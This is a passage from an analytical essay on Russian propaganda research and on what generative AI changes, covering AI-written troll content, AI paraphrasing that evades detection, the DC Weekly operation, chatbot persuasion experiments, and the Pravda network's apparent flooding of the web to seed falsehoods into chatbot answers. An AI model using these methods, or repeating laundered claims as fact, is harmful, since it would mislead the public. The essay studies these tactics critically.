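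Russian propagandists therefore seem to care about consistency more than the model allows, at least on the main themes of a long war. They contradict themselves most when an event surprises them or the first explanation fails, as with MH17.

### Persuasion

A flood of propaganda could succeed in several ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. It could persuade people. It could change what they pay attention to and talk about, even without changing their opinions, which is called agenda-setting. It could also leave them confused, or so cynical that they trust nobody.

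The most detailed evidence on persuasion abroad comes from the 2016 US presidential election. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, studied 1,496 Americans who agreed to share their Twitter account details. The polling firm YouGov surveyed them between April and the end of October, then asked after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected eight months of posts from the accounts these people followed and identified those by the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg troll factory where Burkhard had worked.

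The campaign's posts may have reached 32 million Americans, but 1 per cent of the participants accounted for 70 per cent of the exposures, and 10 per cent accounted for 98 per cent. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians, which put the Russian share at less than 3 per cent. Paul and Matthews expected a high volume of propaganda to drown out competing messages, but on Twitter, posts from American media and politicians far outnumbered the Russian ones.

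People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, and most of those Republicans were likely to vote for Trump anyway.

The researchers compared each person's earlier and later answers. Participants with more Russian posts in their feeds did not move towards Trump on eight issues, such as the border wall with Mexico, and did not come to see the candidates as further apart. The associations averaged about 0.05 standard deviations, and the researchers could rule out anything above 0.2 for 17 of the 18 measures.

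The best estimate was that exposure reduced the vote for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 per cent interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so even a 0.78-point rise among users would mean roughly one voter in 600 switching from Clinton to Trump.

Eady and colleagues caution that they did not assign people to see Russian posts at random, and that they knew what appeared in a user's feed but not what the user read. They also did not study Facebook, or the hacking and leaking of Democratic emails. They suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which gave them a reason to doubt the election.

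In *From Panic to Policy* (2024), the security scholar Gavin Wilde argues that American fears of foreign propaganda have repeatedly gone beyond the evidence. In the 1920s and 1930s, writers such as Walter Lippmann assumed that the media could directly mould a gullible public. Later researchers mocked this as the "hypodermic needle" model, and the sociologist Joseph Klapper argued that the media mostly reinforce opinions people already hold. Wilde thinks social media and personal data have revived the old assumption, but it remains unproven. Wilde also warns that governments may lose faith in their own citizens and blame foreigners for problems that began at home.

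The weakest part of this argument is Wilde's reasoning that if researchers cannot work out how media affect people, foreign propagandists probably can't either. Propagandists can succeed without knowing why, so they don't need to separate the effect of propaganda from everything else that influences a voter, as researchers do. The 2016 result is also limited to one campaign on one platform over eight months, so it cannot rule out the effects of years of exposure, or of a channel that people choose to watch every evening.

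Television seems to have more influence than social media. Maschmeyer, Abrahams and colleagues (2025), in *Donetsk don't tell*, surveyed 903 Ukrainians before the 2022 invasion about 15 false or misleading narratives that Russia had promoted. People who watched partisan television channels had heard more of the narratives and agreed with more of them. People who followed partisan social media channels were no more likely to agree, with the one marked exception of YouTube. The researchers suggest that a television station already has a large audience and some credibility, while a new social media account has neither. They also stress that influence operations had limited effect overall, even though conditions in Ukraine were close to ideal for them.

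People may watch a channel because they already agree with it. In a 2018 study of Ukraine's 2014 elections, Leonid Peisakhin and Arturas Rozenas accounted for this by comparing places that could receive Russian television with places that could not because of terrain and transmitter location. Pro-Russian parties did better where the signal reached. The effect was strongest among voters who already leaned towards Russia, so the broadcasts polarized Ukrainians further.

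RT may also persuade foreigners when they watch or read it. In experiments published in 2021, Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter showed RT's material to Americans, who then became 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to want the United States to give up its global leadership role. Telling them that the Russian government paid for RT did not remove the effect. Their opinion of Russia did not improve. The experiments also supplied an audience, which RT normally has to attract on its own.

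### Agenda-setting

Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University argue that Russian operations now aim mainly to change what people talk about. *Measuring the Impact of State-Sponsored Narrative Laundering*, their 2026 paper with colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, tests how well this works. They explained the work to Jackson and Hendrix (2026) in the interview *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*.

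Their subject was Storm-1516, a Russian network that has spread invented stories in the West since 2023. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), the network has links to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and its members probably include former employees of the troll factory. JD Vance, the US vice president, has repeated one of the network's stories.

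The network uses what Warren and Linvill call narrative laundering. It invents a story, places it somewhere online, and gets social media influencers to pass it to communities that want to believe it. If this succeeds, ordinary people repeat the story without knowing where it came from. This resembles the use of hidden and apparently independent sources that Paul and Matthews described.

The researchers followed 11 stories about the supposed extravagance of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, over about a year and a half. One claimed that he bought a villa in Egypt, another that he owned a Bugatti sports car, and a third that his wife spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery in New York. Before each story appeared, almost nobody on X (formerly Twitter) mentioned Zelenskyy together with a word such as "Cartier", and it was hard to discuss the story without using that word. The researchers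 could therefore measure a story's reach by the share of posts about Zelenskyy that contained the word. They also read a large sample of posts to check that this measure was not misleading.

In the week after a story appeared, it accounted for an average of about 8 per cent of the conversation about Zelenskyy. Because the baseline was close to zero, this is stronger evidence of an effect than high view or follower counts would be. Linvill said any marketing company would be proud of such a share. He added that the conversation can matter even if nobody changes their mind, because politicians may take it as a guide to what the public believes.

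However, the 8 per cent measures attention. It includes posts by the network's own influencers, and posts that mock or debunk the Cartier story, since they contain the same words as posts that endorse it. The stories measured also may not be typical. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, reported that the Clemson team had linked at least 52 narratives to Storm-1516 by October 2024, and those without a distinctive word would be much harder to measure.

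The team also traced the stories into Google searches, which suggest that people wanted to know more, but not that they believed the stories. In October, DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) still treated the influence of such campaigns on public opinion as an open question.

The 11 stories all portray Zelenskyy as corrupt and do not contradict one another. Storm-1516 therefore appears to get attention through volume, speed and hidden sources, without relying on the inconsistency that Paul and Matthews found puzzling.

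### Confusion and cynicism

Alyukov and colleagues write that cascades of contradictory explanations make citizens cynical and distrustful of all sources, but they measured the words that the media and social media users chose, not trust or cynicism. The political scientist Anton Shirikov has tested what people believe inside Russia, where they see far more of this propaganda than foreigners do.

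In the summer of 2020, Shirikov asked Russians to judge 50 news headlines in an online quiz, and he reported the results in a memo for PONARS Eurasia, an academic network. Participants believed the true stories 55 per cent of the time and the false ones 33 per cent of the time. In similar studies in the United States and 16 other countries, people believed 57 to 60 per cent of true stories and 30 to 32 per cent of false ones. If propaganda had taught Russians to doubt everything, they should have believed far fewer of the true stories.

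Their politics made a bigger difference. Putin's supporters believed 41 per cent of the false propaganda stories, and his critics believed 31 per cent, although the two groups judged neutral stories similarly. Some 74 per cent of supporters believed a story that California had banned the words "husband" and "wife" because of same-sex marriage, but only about 15 per cent believed the true story that Putin had signed a law giving himself lifetime immunity from prosecution.

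In *How Propaganda Works*, Shirikov (2022) explains this pattern with a theory of "affirmation propaganda". Shirikov argues that when a ruler already has a large following, the best use of state media is to keep those followers by affirming their beliefs, not to win over opponents. Agreeable stories also convince supporters that the outlet is on their side and so deserves their trust. In one experiment, attributing some stories to a state outlet, without changing their text, made Putin's supporters more likely to believe them.

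A follow-up survey in early 2022 asked people why they believed or rejected each of 33 messages. Many said they had heard a story before or had found it in other outlets. This is normally a sensible check, but in Russia people who relied on it believed more false stories, because state outlets repeat one another. The finding supports what Paul and Matthews wrote about repetition and multiple sources. It also suggests that contradictions would make the propaganda less convincing, since outlets that disagree cannot confirm each other's stories.

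These surveys do not show how supporters came to like Putin, and years of propaganda may have helped. They also do not rule out confusion among the minority who oppose him. An online experiment with 2,949 Russians in autumn 2023 looked at this more directly. Everyone read a Telegram post about either a Russian missile strike in Ukraine or inflation. Some also read a second post, in the style of a fact-check, that called the first one fake. Some of these fact-checks took the government's side and others took the opposition's.

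The fact-checks made the original posts less credible but did not reduce trust in the media generally. They also made people slightly more inclined to say that the conflict was too complicated to assign blame, by 0.15 points on a scale from −2 to 2. This effect appeared only among critics of the government, and was 0.36 points among those critical of Putin. The researchers suggest that uncertainty gives critics an excuse to avoid a judgement that is risky or painful in wartime Russia.

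That would be useful to the Kremlin, which does not need to convert its opponents if it can keep them undecided. But the contradiction in this experiment was between the government's account and the opposition's, and fact-checks from either side seemed to have the effect. Participants did not read several incompatible stories from the government itself, like those that viewers of *Vesti* saw in 2015.

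## What has generative AI changed?

Generative AI has made propaganda almost free to write, and chatbots have become a new channel for it. In experiments, chatbots change people's minds by making many factual claims quickly, which is the best evidence so far that the number of claims in a Gish gallop can persuade people. But propagandists still have to get people's attention, and researchers have yet to show that AI has helped a real campaign change many minds. AI also makes refutation cheaper, though it helps least when a story is brand new.

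### The cost of a troll's shift

The troll factory's quota of 135 comments, at 200 characters each, comes to 27,000 characters a shift. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about four characters in English, so a shift's comments come to about 6,750 tokens. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, a model would write them for about 10 cents, one three-hundredth of an assumed wage of $30 a shift. Russian text takes more tokens, and the model would also have to process the posts it was answering, but even ten times as many tokens would cost only about a dollar.

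Writing was probably a small part of the work, though. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that 400 people at the Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at the height of the 2016 campaign. Each person therefore averaged two or three a week, far below the quota for forum comments. The output and the quota may not count the same things, but the staff also had 470 pages, accounts and groups to run. A propagandist who can generate text for free still needs readers and accounts that platforms will not delete. Jackson and Hendrix note that X recently took down a single network of 200,000 accounts.

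AI helps propagandists avoid detection. Accounts that all post the same text are easy to find, but AI can reword each post. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025), Dash, Xu and colleagues had ChatGPT reword posts from two American disinformation campaigns, one about a stolen election and one about COVID-19. The new versions had a 44 per cent more varied vocabulary and kept almost the same meaning. Software for detecting AI-written text performed poorly on them.

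Rewording should also make one author look like many independent people, which the multiple-source effect requires. In an experiment with 1,200 people, those who saw the reworded posts thought the campaign's story had wider support than a control group did. Those who saw identical posts did not differ significantly from the control group, but they did not differ significantly from the reworded-post group either. Neither kind of post significantly increased belief in the false claims across the whole sample.

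### What propagandists have done with it

The most detailed evidence from a real campaign concerns DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023. At first the operators copied stories almost word for word, mostly from RT and The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site. On 20 September they began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the operators accidentally published some of the model's notes along with the articles.

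Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Output had dropped in the two months before the change, so the researchers used the busier period before that as their baseline. They cannot rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as hiring more people.

The average article also mixed more topics. The researchers sorted the text into 28 topics and calculated each article's entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of the article that belongs to each topic. Entropy is zero for an article on one topic and rises as the article spreads over more. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, though this doesn't show whether the site as a whole covered a wider range. A separate analysis found much more about guns and crime, even after allowing for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

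The articles did not become noticeably less convincing as output grew. *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (Dolan, 2025) describes a survey in which 880 American adults read articles about the invasion of Ukraine from before or after the site began using GPT-3. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they agreed with the articles or how credible they found the site. The earlier articles were copied from other outlets, so GPT-3, an old model even then, had roughly matched the partisan journalists whose work it replaced.

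Most of this material was there to make the site look genuine. The operation used DC Weekly to launder more than a dozen invented stories, including one that Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, which some members of Congress repeated. The model's leaked notes also show that the operators were using AI to keep their message consistently critical of American support for Ukraine, cynical about NATO and favourable to Trump.

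Operation Overload is the closest known case of a Gish gallop aimed at the people who refute false claims. The Finnish company CheckFirst and the nonprofit Reset Tech described it in 2024. Pro-Russian operators made fake videos and images, often carrying the logos of real news organisations, then emailed fact-checkers and newsrooms to ask whether the material was genuine. They contacted more than 800 organisations. Each request took up a checker's time, and a published debunking could bring the fake to people who would not otherwise have seen it.

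CheckFirst and Reset Tech counted 230 pieces of content in the year to June 2024 and 587 in eight months of the following year, nearly four times as many per month. Most of the 587 were made with AI tools. Fact-checkers are still better off than Gish's opponents because they can ignore a request without appearing to lose.

Propagandists have also used AI to place articles in established outlets. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Russian and Iranian operations had done this using ChatGPT and fake journalists. It rated the two campaigns 4 and 5 out of 6 for severity, its first high-impact ratings, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026).

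### Persuasion by volume

Unlike the finished articles on DC Weekly, a chatbot can respond to a reader's objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about a political issue. They told each model to use one of eight strategies, such as storytelling or appeals to moral values. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for an instruction just to be persuasive. Each additional factual claim was associated with a further 0.3 points, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point in total.

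More claims also meant more false ones. Overall, 81 per cent of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, but when the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its accuracy fell to 62 per cent, from 78 per cent with other strategies. The falsehoods themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told another model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. If this holds for propaganda, ignoring the truth helps propagandists mainly by letting them make more claims.

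In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They paid the debaters to prepare, but AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas AI produced 294 words in under a second.

The researchers then limited AI to human length and speed. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75 per cent. Participants could barely tell when a partner's claims were inaccurate.

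This is much more direct evidence for the Gish gallop than the older research on persuasion. If people averaged the strength of the arguments they heard, 37 claims would work no better than 12 of the same quality. But the limit changed the length and speed of the replies as well as the number of claims, so any of these could have mattered. Unlike a debate audience, the participants also heard no opponent and could ask questions whenever they liked.

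The effect faded considerably. When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

A propagandist would also have to get people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another group had an ordinary chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation. The secret arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy), and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36 (21 points).

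The secret chatbot could argue only when the user's own interests led to the subject, which probably explains much of the difference. Propaganda on social media has the same limitation, and a worse one, because a post cannot answer objections. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

### Chatbots as a channel

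Hundreds of millions of people ask chatbots questions, so a propagandist who could influence the answers would not need to attract an audience. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and Telegram posts in dozens of languages, may be an attempt to do this. It publishes millions of articles a year but has few human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, argued that the articles were aimed at AI models. When NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about false claims the network had spread, the chatbots repeated the claims 33 per cent of the time.

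Maxim Alyukov, one of the researchers who studied Russian television, tested this explanation with three colleagues later that year. They asked four chatbots about a range of Kremlin claims and found that 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites. Most of these references came up on narrow questions that reliable outlets had hardly covered. Researchers call this lack of coverage a data void. The chatbots may have cited Pravda because they could find little else.

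The tests used different questions, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but they suggest different things about what a propagandist has to do. If volume gets a story into chatbot answers, millions of articles could distort answers even on well-covered subjects. If data voids are responsible, volume helps much less than being first. Paul and Matthews also considered being first an advantage of Russian propaganda.

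An incident during the 2026 US midterm elections fits the second explanation. On 20 October a video, probably made with AI, falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account. Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, the network behind the Zelenskyy stories. The next morning Google's AI Overview and Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation, according to NewsGuard. AI Overview cited sources that did not mention it.

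Jessica Brandt, a former US intelligence official, describes the case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026). She thinks that a chatbot gave the claim "the authority of an answer rather than a post". No authoritative rebuttal existed yet for the models to find. Brandt adds that Storm-1516 may have benefited without targeting chatbots. The case shows that the chatbots repeated the story, but not how many users asked about it or believed the answer.

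Others are more clearly trying to influence chatbots. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a fake American think tank that a marketing firm created while working for the Israeli government. It published more than 100 unsigned reports in just over a week, apparently to sway search engines and AI assistants.

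### Does more supply matter?

Researchers disagree about how much effect all this easily produced material will have. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), a paper by 22 researchers, warns of groups of AI agents that imitate human communities and adapt to the people they meet. Conventional bots repeat slogans, but the agents in a swarm would remember earlier conversations, keep distinct personalities and divide the work among themselves. They could make a fringe opinion look like a consensus.

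*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up about Africa, reports no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. The researchers expect people and AI to work together first, with people supplying local knowledge and credibility while AI handles translation and variation. Only 36 per cent of people in the region they studied used the internet in 2025, which limits a swarm's direct reach. But those online include many of the journalists and politicians who set the agenda for everyone else, and they could mistake a fake consensus for public opinion.

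Propagandists already appear to work in this mixed way. DiResta reports that Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and that a former editor-in-chief of Russia's Sputnik Moldova used it to produce articles. In *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, Drozdiak (2026) found that US officials had similar concerns about planning.

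Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that such fears were overblown. They said the internet already held far more misinformation than anyone could read, most people saw little of it, and the minority who wanted it could easily find it. Producing more would change little unless demand also grew. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts the newer evidence that chatbots can persuade people, but says that getting their attention is harder.

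Cost estimates support Simon's argument. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared chatbots with traditional campaigning, including the cost of reaching voters. According to Simon, they estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. By these estimates, AI cuts the cost of persuading a voter by about half at most, even though it may cut the cost of writing a troll's comments by a factor of 300. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no evidence that the large effects seen in experiments have appeared in real politics.

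This argument is strongest against the idea that more propaganda produces proportionately more persuasion. It is weaker against the idea that propaganda can set the agenda, because a few successful stories can be enough to do that. Storm-1516 can try dozens of stories and needs only one to catch on, as with the Cartier receipt or the Talarico video. Each attempt costs less with AI, so the network can tolerate more failures.

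### Cheaper refutation

AI also reduces the work of checking a claim. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims in their 2025 experiments. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. At a hypothetical ten minutes per claim, one person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 39 years to rate them all.

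Chatbots can also refute false claims. In the experiments reported in *Just the Facts* (2026), people talked with an AI that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 12 points on average when the AI gave only relevant facts and counterarguments and had no instruction to persuade. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. The effect was much weaker when the AI had to argue without evidence.

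In another version, the AI wrote less and made about 18 claims per conversation instead of 26, but it persuaded just as well. This may conflict only slightly with the idea that more claims persuade more. If the pattern from the debaters' study applied here, a cut of that size would reduce persuasion by only about 1.5 points, which the experiment could easily have missed. People answering a gallop may therefore not need to match it claim for claim.

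However, the same technology can also promote false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. Both versions substantially changed people's beliefs, and participants trusted the conspiracy-promoting AI more than the debunking one. Still, a later correction reversed the increase in conspiracy belief, and very large changes in belief were more common when the AI argued against the theory. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracies, but a propagandist who runs a model privately has no reason to give it that instruction.

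Refuting a false claim takes longer than making one, and how much of that time AI can save depends on which part of the work is slow. A scientist debating a creationist could have AI prepare an answer to every likely claim, but would still need two minutes to say each answer aloud.

AI also helps less with invented events, because it can only draw on what someone has already established. The BBC could have used a model to check within seconds how high an Su-25 can fly, but a reporter still had to go to the airbase and find Captain Voloshin. On the morning after the Talarico video appeared, nobody had yet done similar reporting on it, and chatbots repeated the story instead of refuting it.
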